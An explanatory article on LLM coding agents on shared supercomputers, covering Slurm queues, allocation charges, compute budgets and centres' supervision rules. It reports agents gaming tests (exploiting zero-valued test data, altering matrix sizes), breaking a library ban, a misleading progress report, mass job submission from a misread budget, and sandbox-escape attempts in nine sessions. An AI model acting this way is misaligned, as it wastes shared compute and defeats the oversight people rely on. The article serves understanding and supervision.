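# LLM coding agents on shared supercomputers: compute budgets, risks and human supervision

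## How coding agents use a shared supercomputer

A supercomputer at a university or national laboratory is usually a cluster of hundreds or thousands of linked computers, called nodes, that many research groups share. A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and reads the result. Researchers now run these agents on clusters, where an agent can write a scientific program, compile it, submit it to run on many nodes and interpret the output, whether or not its user is watching. The agent works through the user's login and uses computing time that belongs to a whole project.

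In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) measured a Harvard cluster with more than 1,740 compute nodes, 122,000 processor cores and 2,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that train AI models and run many simulations). About 7.1 million jobs were submitted to it by 1,611 people between July 7 and August 1, 2026.

### The machine and its queue

Users connect to a login node, a shared machine for editing files, compiling programs and submitting work to the compute nodes, which run the heavy calculations. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, limits each user of its Perlmutter machine to 30 GB of memory and 12.5% of the processors on a login node, because one person's runaway program slows down everyone else.

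Users must request compute nodes through a scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. To do this, a user submits a batch job, which is a script that requests processors, memory and time. Many centres use Slurm, which groups nodes into partitions. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes partitions as job queues with their own limits. On the guide's sample cluster, jobs can run for up to 30 minutes in the debugging partition and up to 16 hours in the ordinary one. Slurm copies only the script to the compute nodes. Programs and data normally sit on a shared filesystem that both login and compute nodes can read, so an agent's edit on the login node takes effect in the next job.

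Arrival time is only one of the things that decide a job's place in the queue. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* sets out the usual calculation, a weighted sum of factors that each run from 0 to 1:

priority = (age weight × age factor) + (fair-share weight × fair-share factor) + other terms

The age factor grows while a job waits. The fair-share factor compares the share of the machine promised to a group with what the group has used, and it falls with heavy use. One sample configuration sets the fair-share weight at 10,000 and the age weight at 1,000, and the age factor stops growing after two weeks. Under those settings, a new job from a group with a fair-share factor of 0.6 scores 6,000 on these two terms, while a job from a heavier-using group with a factor of 0.3 scores 4,000 after two weeks in the queue. Groups that have used more than their share can still run jobs when the machine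 would otherwise be idle, and past use gradually stops counting. Harvard's scheduler calculates fair-share by research group, so one member's agent can delay the jobs of everyone else in the group.

Each job also has a wall-time limit, the most elapsed time it may run before the scheduler stops it. Short requests tend to start sooner because the scheduler can fit them into gaps between larger jobs. NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, warns that requesting the maximum time typically delays a job's start. If the requested time is too short, the scheduler stops the job before it finishes.

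### What a job costs

An allocation is the amount of computing a project may use, counted in node-hours, credits or points. Centres differ in their units, but the charge for a job generally takes this form:

charge = resources held × time held × rate

NERSC calculates a job's charge by multiplying the number of nodes, the hours they run and a rate that combines a priority factor with a factor for the type of machine. It charges 500 node-hours for a job that runs on 100 nodes for five hours at the standard rate. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) charges 10 units for an hour on an ordinary node of its Kestrel machine and 100 for an hour on a GPU node.

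The formula counts every node a job reserves, whether or not the job uses it. If a job reserves 100 nodes and computes on one, NERSC charges for all 100, because nobody else could have used the other 99. NERSC charges only for the time the job runs, so a job that requests five hours and ends after one is charged for one hour. If a program hangs, the charge keeps growing until someone cancels the job or it reaches its wall-time limit. The maximum charge is therefore roughly nodes × time limit × rate, which a supervisor can calculate from the script before the job runs.

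Stopping a project that has used more than its allocation can take longer. NERSC finalises its accounts once a day, in the early morning, and only then restricts a project with a negative balance to lowest-priority jobs. Unless a scheduler setting enforces a limit sooner, an agent could run over the allocation for most of a day.

### The agent's loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's agent Codex works. The agent software, meaning the program around the model, combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to run a command. If it requests a command, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single user request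 can lead to hundreds of commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives much the same account of that company's agent.

The model itself only receives and produces text. In most set-ups it runs in the vendor's data centre, so the source code and logs an agent reads leave the cluster as part of the prompt. A few supercomputing centres host their own models as an alternative.

When the prompt nears the model's length limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. A researcher who typed "use no more than 20 node-hours" on Monday cannot assume that the instruction is still in the prompt on Tuesday. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the software loads at the start of every session.

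### One task from edit to resubmission

Suppose a researcher has a program called heat, which simulates the warming of a metal plate in 1,000 time steps. The researcher asks an agent to make the program save its results more often and to check that it still runs on two nodes. The agent searches the source files, reads the relevant part, changes a few lines and runs the compiler. The compiler reports an error, the error text goes into the prompt, and the agent corrects the line and compiles again. Then it writes a script:

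```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --account=plate01
#SBATCH --partition=debug
#SBATCH --nodes=2
#SBATCH --ntasks=8
#SBATCH --time=00:10:00
#SBATCH --output=heat-%j.out
srun ./heat
```

The lines that start with #SBATCH are the request to the scheduler. SchedMD's *sbatch*, the manual page for the submission command, defines each option.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `#!/bin/bash` | Names the program that interprets the script |
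| `--account` | Names the project that pays for the job (this is separate from the user's login) |
| `--partition` | Chooses the queue, here the one for short tests |
| `--nodes` | Asks for two compute nodes |
| `--ntasks` | Asks for room to run eight parallel processes |
| `--time` | Sets the wall-time limit, here ten minutes |
| `--output` | Names the file for the program's output; Slurm puts the job number in place of `%j` |
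| `srun ./heat` | Starts the program on the nodes that the scheduler has assigned |

The agent submits the script with the command sbatch. Slurm returns a job number at once, say 469, but the job may wait in the queue for minutes or days. The agent can check on it with squeue, which lists jobs as pending or running. Frequent checks put load on the scheduler, and NERSC suggests that anyone who repeats a command automatically leave about five minutes between runs. An sbatch option avoids the repeated checks by making the command return only when the job has ended.

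When job 469 ends, the agent opens heat-469.out and finds that the output stops at step 600. The scheduler's record shows that the job hit its time limit. The agent could ask for 20 minutes or for four nodes, and either change would double the maximum node-hours the next attempt could use. Or it could check whether the extra saving has made the program slow, which might use no node-hours. The agent can't tell from the log alone which is right, so debugging the job now includes a small decision about how much compute to use. The agent picks one option, edits the script and submits again. Zheng and colleagues measured a median of 16.3 minutes for this cycle of submitting, inspecting, editing and resubmitting in agents' sessions at Harvard.

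Each of these trials can use at most a third of a node-hour, so ten failures hardly matter to the project. A production run on 100 nodes for five hours uses as much compute as 1,500 trials at that limit, so a mistake that appears only at that size wastes a lot of compute. NERSC reports that models commonly invent Slurm options, confuse login-node and compute-node work, and treat GPUs as available without requesting them properly. Slurm rejects options that don't exist, but it can't detect that a valid request for eight nodes should have been for one.

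### Where the agent runs

Agent software is easiest to start on a login node, where the files and submission commands are already available. NERSC accepts this in most cases, provided that long or heavy computation runs elsewhere. However, agents launch compilations, tests and other processes that compete with other people's work. Harvard's Kempner Institute therefore tells users in *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* to keep agents off login nodes, and at MIT a script kills any agent it finds on the computer science laboratory's submission servers. Some users may be running an agent on a login node without realising it. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* notes that when the VS Code editor on a laptop connects to the Finnish university's cluster over SSH, the standard method of secure remote login, any agent extension runs on the login node.

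On a compute node, the agent runs inside its own job. This keeps it off the login node, but the whole session counts against the allocation, including time spent waiting for the model to reply or for the user to return. MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices* recommends an ordinary partition for this, to avoid holding an idle GPU while editing files. A compute node also makes it easier to confine the agent. *Using coding agents on Alps*, from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), shows how to run one in a container, a software environment that exposes only the directories the user lists. The user can leave Slurm out of the container so that the agent cannot submit jobs, though network access stays open.

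The agent software can also stay on the user's own computer and reach the cluster from outside, either by sending commands over SSH or by submitting jobs through a web interface such as FirecREST. LUMI's *Infrastructure for AI agents* describes a small server that users of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland run on their own machines to pass an agent's requests to FirecREST, with guardrails in place. CSCS recommends running the agent either on the user's own computer or on a compute node. Running the agent locally keeps its own processes off the cluster, but commands sent over SSH still run there, and the jobs join the same queue. CSCS warns that an agent can overload the filesystem or flood the scheduler with small jobs wherever it runs.

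### Whose permissions the agent uses

In all three places the agent normally acts as the account holder, using that person's login, permissions and allocation. The *Usage policy* of CSC, Finland's national computing centre, states that any command an agent runs executes under the user's personal account. The account often gives the agent more access than the task needs, including project directories where colleagues keep their data and the right to submit jobs against the whole group's allocation.

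The scheduler's records therefore list each job under a person's user name and a project name, whether a human or a model wrote the script. To tell the two apart at Harvard, Zheng and colleagues had to trace the origins of processes on the login nodes. They counted a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program, and as a human's if it descended from an interactive terminal with no agent in between. They excluded processes that fit neither description.

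Agent software can narrow these permissions with a sandbox, a set of technical limits on the files, network and processes that the agent can reach. But most sandboxes cover only the node where the agent runs. A job that the agent submits runs on another machine, outside the sandbox. According to CSCS, the job has full access to the user's account. So even if the sandbox stops the agent from writing to a colleague's directory, the agent can still submit a script that writes there, whether on purpose or because of a wrong path.

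Coding agents can cause two kinds of harm on a shared supercomputer. They can run wasteful or disruptive jobs that drain a project's allocation or slow the machine for other people, and they can read, change or delete files outside their task. CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, from the University of Southern California, notes that a single wrong command can slow a login node for hundreds of users or delete the wrong directory. The two harms need different remedies, because a cap on node-hours limits wasted computing but does not restore deleted data.

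There are roughly five views on how to supervise agents. One is that an agent should get a fixed compute budget and then run unattended, as in a 2025 experiment in Nagoya that used a budget of points. Many centres instead hold the account holder responsible for each command the agent runs, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself", as Purdue University's RCAC puts it in *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*. *Coding Agents*, from the University of Utah's CHPC, is stricter and tells users to let no command run without their explicit approval. A fourth view is that much of the checking should be left to software that allows, refuses or refers a job request before it reaches the scheduler. CARC's safety layer for Claude Code and Codex takes a similar approach. Finally, Zheng and colleagues argue that centres should stop treating agents as ordinary users and make them "first-class principals", parties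 that the system recognises in their own right, with interfaces and policies suited to how they work.

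## The case for unattended runs within a compute budget

Performance tuning, the work of making a correct program run faster, is mostly trial and error. A programmer changes how the program divides its work or moves its data, compiles and runs it, checks how long it took, and tries again. Many changes make no difference or slow the program down, and the helpful ones are hard to predict. An agent can repeat this cycle far more often than a person can, but only if it doesn't have to wait for someone to approve every compilation and job.

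On this view, a person should do most of the supervising in advance by setting a goal that software can measure, a time limit, and a compute budget, which is the part of the allocation that the agent may use for the task. The agent will waste some jobs within those limits, but the researchers know beforehand roughly how much compute they can lose. Approving each step might prevent some of that waste, but it would take hours of someone's attention and leave the agent idle overnight.

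There is good evidence that agents need to compile and run their code as they work. In *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026), five models wrote parallel versions of kernels, the short routines that do a program's heavy computation. Of the 108 kernels that an agent compiled at least once, 90 passed the correctness check, compared with only 5 of the 67 that it never compiled. Part of the gap is because the stronger models were also the ones that compiled their code, but an agent that can't compile and run its code has little chance of finding its own mistakes.

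In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) argues for runs that last several days with only occasional oversight. Mishra-Sharma works at Anthropic, which sells the agent. In the example, the agent wrote a program that predicts the pattern of radiation left over from the Big Bang. It could check its results against CLASS, an established program that does the same thing, and aim for agreement within 0.1%. Mishra-Sharma checked progress from a phone, and after a few days the agent's program agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its various outputs.

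The sample job script in that article reserves one GPU for 48 hours, which limits the session to 48 GPU-hours unless the agent submits further jobs from inside it. Mishra-Sharma also recommends a loop that prompts the agent to continue each time it reports that it has finished, up to 20 times, because models sometimes stop early without good reason. One university computing centre in Arizona bans such loops. According to the article, without a specialist watching, the agent for a while tested its program at only one setting of the physical parameters, and it spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. The finished program still does not match CLASS acceptably in every regime.

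### How VibeCodeHPC works

Hayashi, Morita and colleagues (2025), in *VibeCodeHPC*, tried the idea on Flow, Nagoya University's supercomputer. VibeCodeHPC is a set of instructions and scripts that makes several Claude Code sessions work as a team, each in one of four roles.

| Agent | Work |
|---|---|
| Project manager | Turns the user's requirements into tasks, assigns agents to them, manages the budget and decides when to stop |
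| System engineer | Monitors the other agents, analyses their results and draws graphs |
| Programmer | Writes code, compiles it, submits jobs and measures speed |
| Continuous delivery | Publishes versions of the code on GitHub with the user's details removed |

The user starts by writing a requirements file, alone or in conversation with the project manager agent. The file states the goal, the hardware, the accuracy needed, any banned software, the budget and the time limit. The user also supplies the supercomputer's job commands and, ideally, a list of its queues. Without such a list, a programmer agent tried to run code for four GPUs in a queue that offers only one.

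The agents run on the user's own computer, where a programmer agent writes code and sends it to Flow by SFTP (file transfer over SSH). It then compiles the code on the login node and submits a job with pjsub, Flow's counterpart to Slurm's sbatch. When the job ends, the agent reads the result, edits the code and starts again. The requirements forbid it to run anything on the login node except the compiler. A separate program supplies the login key, so the key never enters the model's prompt. Another keeps the SSH connection open so that the user doesn't have to repeat a two-factor login for every command.

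To keep agents working for hours, VibeCodeHPC uses hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments. One hook adds a prompt telling an agent to continue whenever it is about to go idle. Hayashi (2025) explains in English slides, also titled *VibeCodeHPC*, that the first version of this hook listed only the names of the instruction files. The agents didn't open the files, and they gradually lost track of their roles. Later versions include the text of the files. The script picks files at random, weighted toward those most important to the agent's role, and adds a list of the agent's standing tasks.

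The reloading can also restore instructions lost when Claude Code summarises a long session. In the Nagoya runs, this happened at about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The agents could also help each other after a summary. In one exchange, the system engineer agent reported that the continuous delivery agent's prompt had suddenly shrunk, and the project manager then told the continuous delivery agent which files to read again.

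The system gives each agent its own terminal window, where the user can read what the agent is doing and type new instructions during a run.

### A team against a single agent

The main comparison, in September 2025, used Flow's Type II nodes, each with four Nvidia V100 GPUs. The task was to multiply matrices in double precision as fast as possible, starting from a simple program that used no GPU. Each result is a percentage of one V100's theoretical peak of 7.8 trillion double-precision operations per second. One run used a team of six agents, three of them programmers, and the other used a single agent that filled all four roles. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

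| | Team of six | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best valid result | 43.1% of peak | 24.1% of peak |
| Time before stopping | 80 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Time requested | 2–3 hours | 2–3 hours |
| Use of the banned library | Yes, then discarded | Yes |

The team's first version of the code reached 23.1%, and a later one reached 28.0% by keeping more data in the GPU's fastest memory. The best version loaded the next block of data while computing on the current one. A version with larger blocks failed. The team stopped before running one version, which reached 50.6% when it ran after the experiment, according to Hayashi's Japanese slides on the matrix experiment (September 2025).

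One run of each kind is weak evidence because the same agent's results can vary widely on the same task. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Hayashi and colleagues report three runs per set-up, with 45–60 minutes for matrix multiplication and 60–90 minutes for the Himeno benchmark, a small fluid-dynamics program. The single agent outperformed the team in the third matrix run. In a separate experiment with an earlier version of the software, a single agent reached 68.2% of peak in three hours, well above the team's best in September. Hayashi estimates that a single agent performs that steadily only about 10% of the time.

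The team's six sessions also read and write far more text than a single session, though they get no more GPUs. Hayashi estimates that model use for a 90-minute team run costs $200–300 at Anthropic's pay-per-use prices. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of dividing roles from the benefit of using the model more. Adding agents doesn't guarantee progress either. On a different task, eight agents worked for an hour and a half, and their best program was the first simple one.

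### The points budget and its tracker

Flow charges for GPU time in points:

points = elapsed seconds × 0.007 × number of GPUs

One GPU uses 25.2 points an hour, and a node's four GPUs together use 100.8. Under the requirements file, the agents had to use at least 100 points, aim for about 500 and never exceed 1,000.

VibeCodeHPC tracks its compute budget with a Python script that reads job times from a log called ChangeLog. The programmer agents write this log themselves, adding an entry for each version of the code. The script converts the times to points, plots the total and predicts when it will reach the budget's minimum, target and maximum. If an agent writes its entries in a format that the script can't parse, the script doesn't count those jobs and can show zero points even after jobs have run.

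In one early run, when the minimum was 500 points, the tracker couldn't read the log, so the project manager agent concluded that the team would fall far short of the minimum and ordered a huge number of jobs. The researchers noticed and told it to cancel them, which solved the problem. Hayashi then lowered the default minimum and now advises users to keep it low.

The wrong reading would have done less harm if there had been only a maximum, because a minimum gives an agent a reason to submit jobs it doesn't need. The Nagoya group probably wanted a minimum because its agents tend to stop too soon, and requiring them to use a certain number of points is an easy way to keep them working. But an agent can meet that requirement with useless jobs, so it is a poor measure of work. The incident also shows how much the run still depended on someone watching at the right moment.

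Hayashi and colleagues report no run that exceeded the 1,000-point maximum, and they credit budget management with keeping usage low. The lack of an overrun is weak evidence of how agents behave on a tight budget, because the maximum was generous. If each of the three programmer agents had run one job at a time and kept a whole node busy for the full three hours, together they would have used 907 points. The September comparison used one GPU per job, and at that rate three programmers working without a break for 80 minutes would have used about 101 points. The team could hardly have exceeded the maximum without the kind of mass submission that the researchers had stopped in the earlier run. The maximum was also only an instruction to the agents, whereas some schedulers can enforce a budget themselves.

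### Broken rules, and which ones the agents caught

The requirements banned cuBLAS, Nvidia's ready-made library for matrix calculations, because the aim was to see how fast the agents could make their own code. The single agent used it anyway and then ended the session. It also did not publish its code on GitHub, which Hayashi has seen in about 80% of single-agent runs. Hayashi and colleagues suspect that the agent lost its instructions when Claude Code summarised the session.

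A programmer agent on the team broke the same rule. Its version with cuBLAS reached 75.2% of peak, partly by using hardware that computes at lower precision than the task allowed. The system engineer agent reported this to the project manager as a major improvement that had passed the 60% target. The continuous delivery agent then pointed out the ban, and the project manager ordered the programmer to stop. The team removed the result from its graphs.

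This is the best evidence in the study that agents can supervise one another, and the paper treats it as a decisive advantage of the team. But it is a single case, and one agent had already let the violation through. The violation was also easy to spot, because the report to the project manager named the banned library. The job had already run by the time anyone objected, so the check protected the result but saved no compute.

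The agents missed other breaches. The requirements set a minimum of two hours, but the project manager, the agent responsible for enforcing them, ended the session after 80 minutes. In the revised paper's runs, one agent changed the size of the matrices, which can change a program's score without making the program any better, because size affects how fully a GPU is occupied. Another program lacked a necessary synchronisation, a point where one part of a parallel program waits for another, but still passed the tests. Such errors depend on timing, so a program may give the right answer in every test and a wrong one later, on a busier or faster machine.

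By July 2026, VibeCodeHPC could coordinate coding agents from several vendors, and the Nagoya group was developing it further with Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Katagiri, 2026, *LLM-Driven Auto-Tuning for High-Performance Code Generation on Large-Scale HPC*).

### Stronger models without a budget

The models of late 2026 are much better at tuning than Claude Opus 4.1 was. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on rewriting the same 30 numerical routines, in ordinary C, for a GPU. The researchers, mostly at the Japanese institute RIKEN, set no budget. Each of the 840 sessions had an Nvidia B300 GPU to itself, and each agent decided when to stop. The agents could not see the tests that determined the score.

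Zhang and colleagues scored each program against a roofline bound, an estimate of the highest speed the hardware allows:

highest speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

A B300 GPU can move 7.7 terabytes per second. If a routine performs two operations for every byte it moves, it can't exceed 15.4 trillion operations per second, however fast the processor is. This limit assumes the original algorithm and number format, so a program that changes either can exceed it. Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 2.0 times the limit on the routines it completed correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.6 times. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, reached 0.32 times the limit. On a routine that simulates heat spreading through a solid, code from Claude Fable 5.2 ran 2.5 times as fast as a published program that experts had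 tuned by hand.

These agents worked without human guidance, so the results strongly support the claim that an agent can tune code unattended. The results apply to small, well-known routines, and each model tried each routine only once. At least 653 of the 840 programs contained the name of the benchmark routine, which suggests that the routine was in the models' training data.

The same experiment gives the best reason for a budget. A second language model read the record of each session and judged only 6 of the 840 decisions to stop as justified. Each of the four large Claude models kept going without further gains in 14 to 27 of its 30 sessions. OpenAI's models and two of the Gemini models mostly stopped without giving a reason. Longer runs did not reliably produce faster code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked for 172 hours in total and Gemini 4 Neon for 38, yet Neon's code was faster on average.

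The sessions took 909 hours in total and cost $7,128 in model fees. The large Claude models spent 29% to 60% of their time running compilers, tests and other tools, and most models outside the Claude and Gemini families spent less than 20%. So for much of each session, the GPU was reserved but idle while the model produced text. A supercomputing centre would charge for that idle time too. VibeCodeHPC avoids this waste by keeping its agents on the user's computer and requesting a GPU only for tests.

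Unattended sessions also ran into faults that a person would probably have noticed sooner. Five Gemini sessions hung on test programs they had written, and the researchers had to stop them and tell the agents to use a timeout. In another incident, a GPU failed, and 30 sessions ran wholly or mostly on it before the researchers noticed. The agents kept working and estimated the speeds they couldn't measure. Most of the programs were correct, but none written without a working GPU beat the bound. In nine sessions, the agent tried to escape its sandbox.

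An outside limit deals with some of this. One of the models in *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* hit the two-hour limit in 17 of its 35 sessions, often when it already had a correct kernel. It used 49 hours in total, while a related model produced as many correct kernels in 14 hours. A shorter limit would have saved many of those hours. A hard stop also doesn't have to ruin the work. In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), Codex was speeding up a program that searches for neighbouring points when it reached a spending cap after 35 minutes. By then it had saved a working version, its tests and a performance report. It also marked the task as unfinished, so the user could decide whether to pay for more time.

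### When the tests stand in for the supervisor

If nobody reads the code during a run, the tests have to catch the errors, and agents are good at finding gaps in tests. In an early round of Omokage, one routine had to find the shortest routes through a network. The test data happened to contain so many zero-length connections that every correct answer was zero. Four models exploited this and scored 24 to 78 times the bound. The researchers replaced the test data with measured internet delays, and after that no program for this routine exceeded the bound.

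Some errors were harder to find. Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for bugs in programs that had passed the hidden tests, and had another agent run the programs to check its claims. They then failed 28 of those programs. Half gave wrong answers on inputs that the task allowed, and the rest had faults such as crashes and hangs. One program from Claude Opus 5.5 hung only on its 2.5-millionth call, which an ordinary test session would be very unlikely to reach but a long production run could.

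Better test design helps. *Can AI Agents Reliably Optimize Computational Chemistry Codes?* (Chow and Li, 2026) splits the work between two agents. A worker agent proposes changes and tries them on one set of calculations, and a controller agent accepts or rejects them on another. The cycle ends when the code reaches a set threshold or the controller has rejected several changes in a row, so the worker doesn't decide when it is finished. Chow and Li used one node of Purdue University's Anvil cluster to test this method on LAMMPS, a widely used molecular simulation program. The time for the targeted calculations fell by 23–27%, depending on the model, and repeat runs with the same model gave different results.

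People still did much of the supervision before the run began. Chow and Li chose the test cases, added easy calculations so that gains on hard ones wouldn't worsen the rest, and in another task capped memory use so that the agent couldn't gain speed just by storing more. Afterwards, they tried the finished code on other molecules. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) describes another precaution, a judge that times each program on inputs the agent has never seen. It flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions as suspicious, about one in 200. With good tests, obvious cheating may be rare enough for people to review each case.

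Scientific software doesn't always come with tests like these. On Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, scientists used Codex and Claude Code in 2026 to install and run molecular simulation programs. Claude Code prepared the configuration for a chemistry package in 10–20 minutes, a job that takes an experienced user one or two hours. Codex tried different ways of starting a training program on two to eight GPUs. One method worked in all seven cases, while the standard Slurm and MPI methods Codex tried failed in every case. Unattended runs look most attractive for tedious searches like this one.

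But scientists supervised these sessions, setting the goals and correcting the agents throughout, and they found that checking the work became the bottleneck. One project to build a simplified model of RNA left about 94,000 files, including scripts, inputs and results. A compute budget would have limited the node-hours used to produce those files, but someone would still have had to check which results were right.

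A person can also control the compute budget and leave the rest of the cycle to the agent. In *ASCEND* (2026), an agent on a laptop wrote code, submitted jobs to a cluster, read the logs of failed runs, then fixed and resubmitted the jobs. The author set the goal and approved requests for resources. This takes the user far less time than approving every command, but the agent must still wait whenever it needs more compute.

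## The case for leaving responsibility with the account holder

The Nagoya group chose a budget for its own runs, but a computing centre needs a rule that covers every group on the machine, whatever agent software its members use and however closely they watch it. The simplest option is to keep the rule that already applies to people, along with the usual limits on login nodes, allocations and running times. On this view, a researcher who uses an agent is still responsible for every command it enters.

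Zheng and colleagues reject a ban on agents because it would give up the agents' benefits and be hard to enforce, since agents use the same shell, files and scheduler commands as people. RCAC's *Local, Targeting the Cluster* describes the set-up that Purdue recommends to most users, in which the agent runs on a laptop and the cluster receives only ordinary SSH commands, so staff who searched the cluster for agent programs would find nothing. A ban would also come late, because 19.5% of the users observed at Harvard in July 2026 were already running agents. A rule that holds the account holder responsible still applies when staff can't detect the agent, and it doesn't need rewriting whenever a vendor releases a new product.

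### The rules at six centres

NERSC, CSCS, LUMI, Harvard, Purdue and Aalto all hold users responsible for what their agents do. NERSC specifies that this covers prompts, commands, code, data, software installation, network activity and resource use. FASRC, which runs Harvard's cluster, includes any data an agent loses or leaks. LUMI's *AI agent guide* adds that the agent itself cannot be held accountable.

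| Centre | Who pays for the agent's jobs | Where it may run | How many agents | What the user must watch | When staff may step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | The project, as for any job | Login node, for light work | No number given | The plan, proposed actions and job requests | No rule specific to agents |
| CSCS | The project | Compute node or user's own computer; asks users to avoid login nodes | No number given | Commands, and load on the filesystem, scheduler and network | May revoke access for unfair use |
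| LUMI | Not stated in its agent guide | LUMI or user's own computer, preferably in a container | Avoid more than one | The session, job settings and installed packages | May end disruptive processes, or any agent on an unstable login node |
| Harvard's FASRC | Not stated, but the user must monitor costs to the lab or university | Login nodes, in limited numbers | Several only if the user monitors them | Sessions, cluster use and model fees | May automate limits on disruptive agents |
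| Purdue's RCAC | The user's allocation | User's own computer, or a login node for light work | No number given | Destructive commands, time limits and the allocation balance | May stop disruptive agents without notice |
| Aalto Scientific Computing | Not stated in its agent guide | User's own computer, or a login server for coding tools | Ideally one | Sessions, job settings and changes to code | Kills agents that threaten stability, if necessary without notice |

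The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of these centres borrowed from each other. LUMI credits Aalto as the source of its guide, and Harvard's warning about automated limits is identical to one of Aalto's sentences. CSC, which published its rules for the Finnish supercomputer Roihu in November 2026, refers users to LUMI's list of common problems.

The centres disagree about where the agent should run. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* recommends running it on Perlmutter, where NERSC has begun to install system-wide safeguards. Those safeguards miss an agent that connects by SSH from a laptop, because it looks like its user. Purdue prefers the laptop because nothing new runs on the cluster and the user needs no new credentials. As a compromise, Aalto has a separate login server for coding tools, which presumably keeps a runaway agent from slowing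 the main one. CSC recommends the user's own computer but also allows a light agent session on a login node if the user supervises it.

Only LUMI and Aalto suggest a number of agents, and their advice to run one would rule out the Nagoya team of six agents. RCAC would rule it out too, since its *Best Practices & Limitations* tells users not to let an agent submit jobs unattended. Elsewhere the duty to supervise is vague. LUMI, Harvard and Aalto ask users to monitor their agents "actively", which leaves unclear whether a researcher may step away during a session.

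### Why Purdue chose engagement

Purdue gives the fullest argument for working with users instead of banning their tools. Its computing centre, RCAC, calls its approach "proactive engagement, not prohibition" and notes that researchers on its clusters already use agents to write job scripts, debug failures and move data. Many of the resulting errors occur because the agents lack local knowledge. An agent may write a script for a scheduler that Purdue doesn't run, or put files on the wrong filesystem. The centre can supply the correct information.

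Lentner (2026), in *Hello Computer*, a talk by RCAC's principal AI scientist, adds an argument about risk. Agents make familiar mistakes happen faster but don't make them bigger, so a centre should strengthen the protections it has before inventing new ones. Lentner matches three risks with existing limits:

- If an agent deletes a project directory, the limits are confirmation prompts and root-squash, a setting that stops an administrator on one machine from having full powers over shared files.
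- If an agent uses up an allocation, the limits are quotas, caps on the number of jobs and automatic checks on the health of nodes.
- If an agent leaks a password or key, the limits are credentials with few powers and regular replacement.

The first two protections are weaker than they appear. Root-squash doesn't stop an agent from deleting files that its user owns, so only the prompt protects the project directory. A quota stops the loss only when the project has nothing left, and Lentner accepts that an agent could reach that point within hours. The distinction between pace and size also fails when errors add up, because one bad job is a nuisance but 500 in an evening can be a different kind of problem. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* takes the opposite position, that the risks "differ substantially" from those of traditional software and call for extra safeguards.

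Lentner also wants users to file a support ticket when an agent gives bad advice about the cluster, so that the centre can see how agents fail. Aalto asks people to tell its staff which agent they use and offers to check the logs with them if something goes wrong. A ban would give users good reason to hide which agents they use and what goes wrong.

### Telling agents about the machine

A centre that holds users responsible can still make mistakes less likely by giving their agents better information. Purdue puts a directory of text files for agents to read, /etc/agents.d, on the login and compute nodes of each cluster. Five files cover the operating environment, storage, software, the scheduler and policy, and a sixth combines them. Each rule gives a fact, the correct command, something the agent must not do and the reason.

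RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Gautschi* reproduces the combined file for one cluster. One entry tells the agent not to enter "standby" as an account name, because it is a priority level that gives free access to idle nodes for up to four hours. Other entries tell the agent to look up the user's accounts and balances before planning a job, and warn that a resubmission loop can quickly exhaust an allocation.

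There is some evidence that agents need this kind of help. At Harvard, 57% of the agent users who had failed jobs ran into the same failure on at least two separate occasions, with a median gap of about nine hours. Zheng and colleagues explain that an agent usually loses what it learned about a failure when the session ends, so the next agent has to learn it again. Many failures come from the shared system. For example, a library may have to be built for the local version of MPI, the standard software for communication between nodes. If the centre documents the solution once, every user's agent can use it.

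According to RCAC's *Shared Context*, though, no agent software reads the files until the user connects it to them, separately on each cluster. This corrects Lentner's slides, which describe the files as context that every agent on a cluster inherits. Connecting Claude Code takes one added line in a settings file. In the laptop set-up that Purdue recommends, the bridge between agent and cluster also makes the files available, but the agent receives them only if it requests them or the user attaches them.

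Purdue also tried to control what agents could do by publishing permission settings for five agent programs, which it described as enforced across its clusters. RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that the settings were withdrawn after testing because users install and configure their own agent software, and a system-wide file does not reliably control it. The centre now supplies only information and leaves permissions to the user. Purdue's failure to enforce the settings is a practical argument for leaving responsibility with the account holder. But the current arrangement lets a careless user run an agent with neither the centre's information nor any approval prompts.

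A second kind of help is a tool server, a program that offers an agent a set of ready-made operations. RCAC has three prototypes, all built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. One searches Purdue's documentation, and another moves data between research storage systems. The third lets an agent check quotas and account balances, list partitions, and submit, inspect or cancel jobs. An agent that can look up an account name has less need to invent one. But this third server doesn't restrict what the agent can do, because it also includes a general tool for running shell commands.

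Utah goes further by supplying the agent software. CHPC offers Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode as modules (packages that users load on the cluster). Each comes with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and a set of skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. These cover the clusters, storage, Slurm accounts and local policies. Because CHPC installs the software, it can build safeguards into the settings, and it expects to make the modules compulsory. This may avoid the problem that made Purdue's settings ineffective, at least for agents that run on the cluster.

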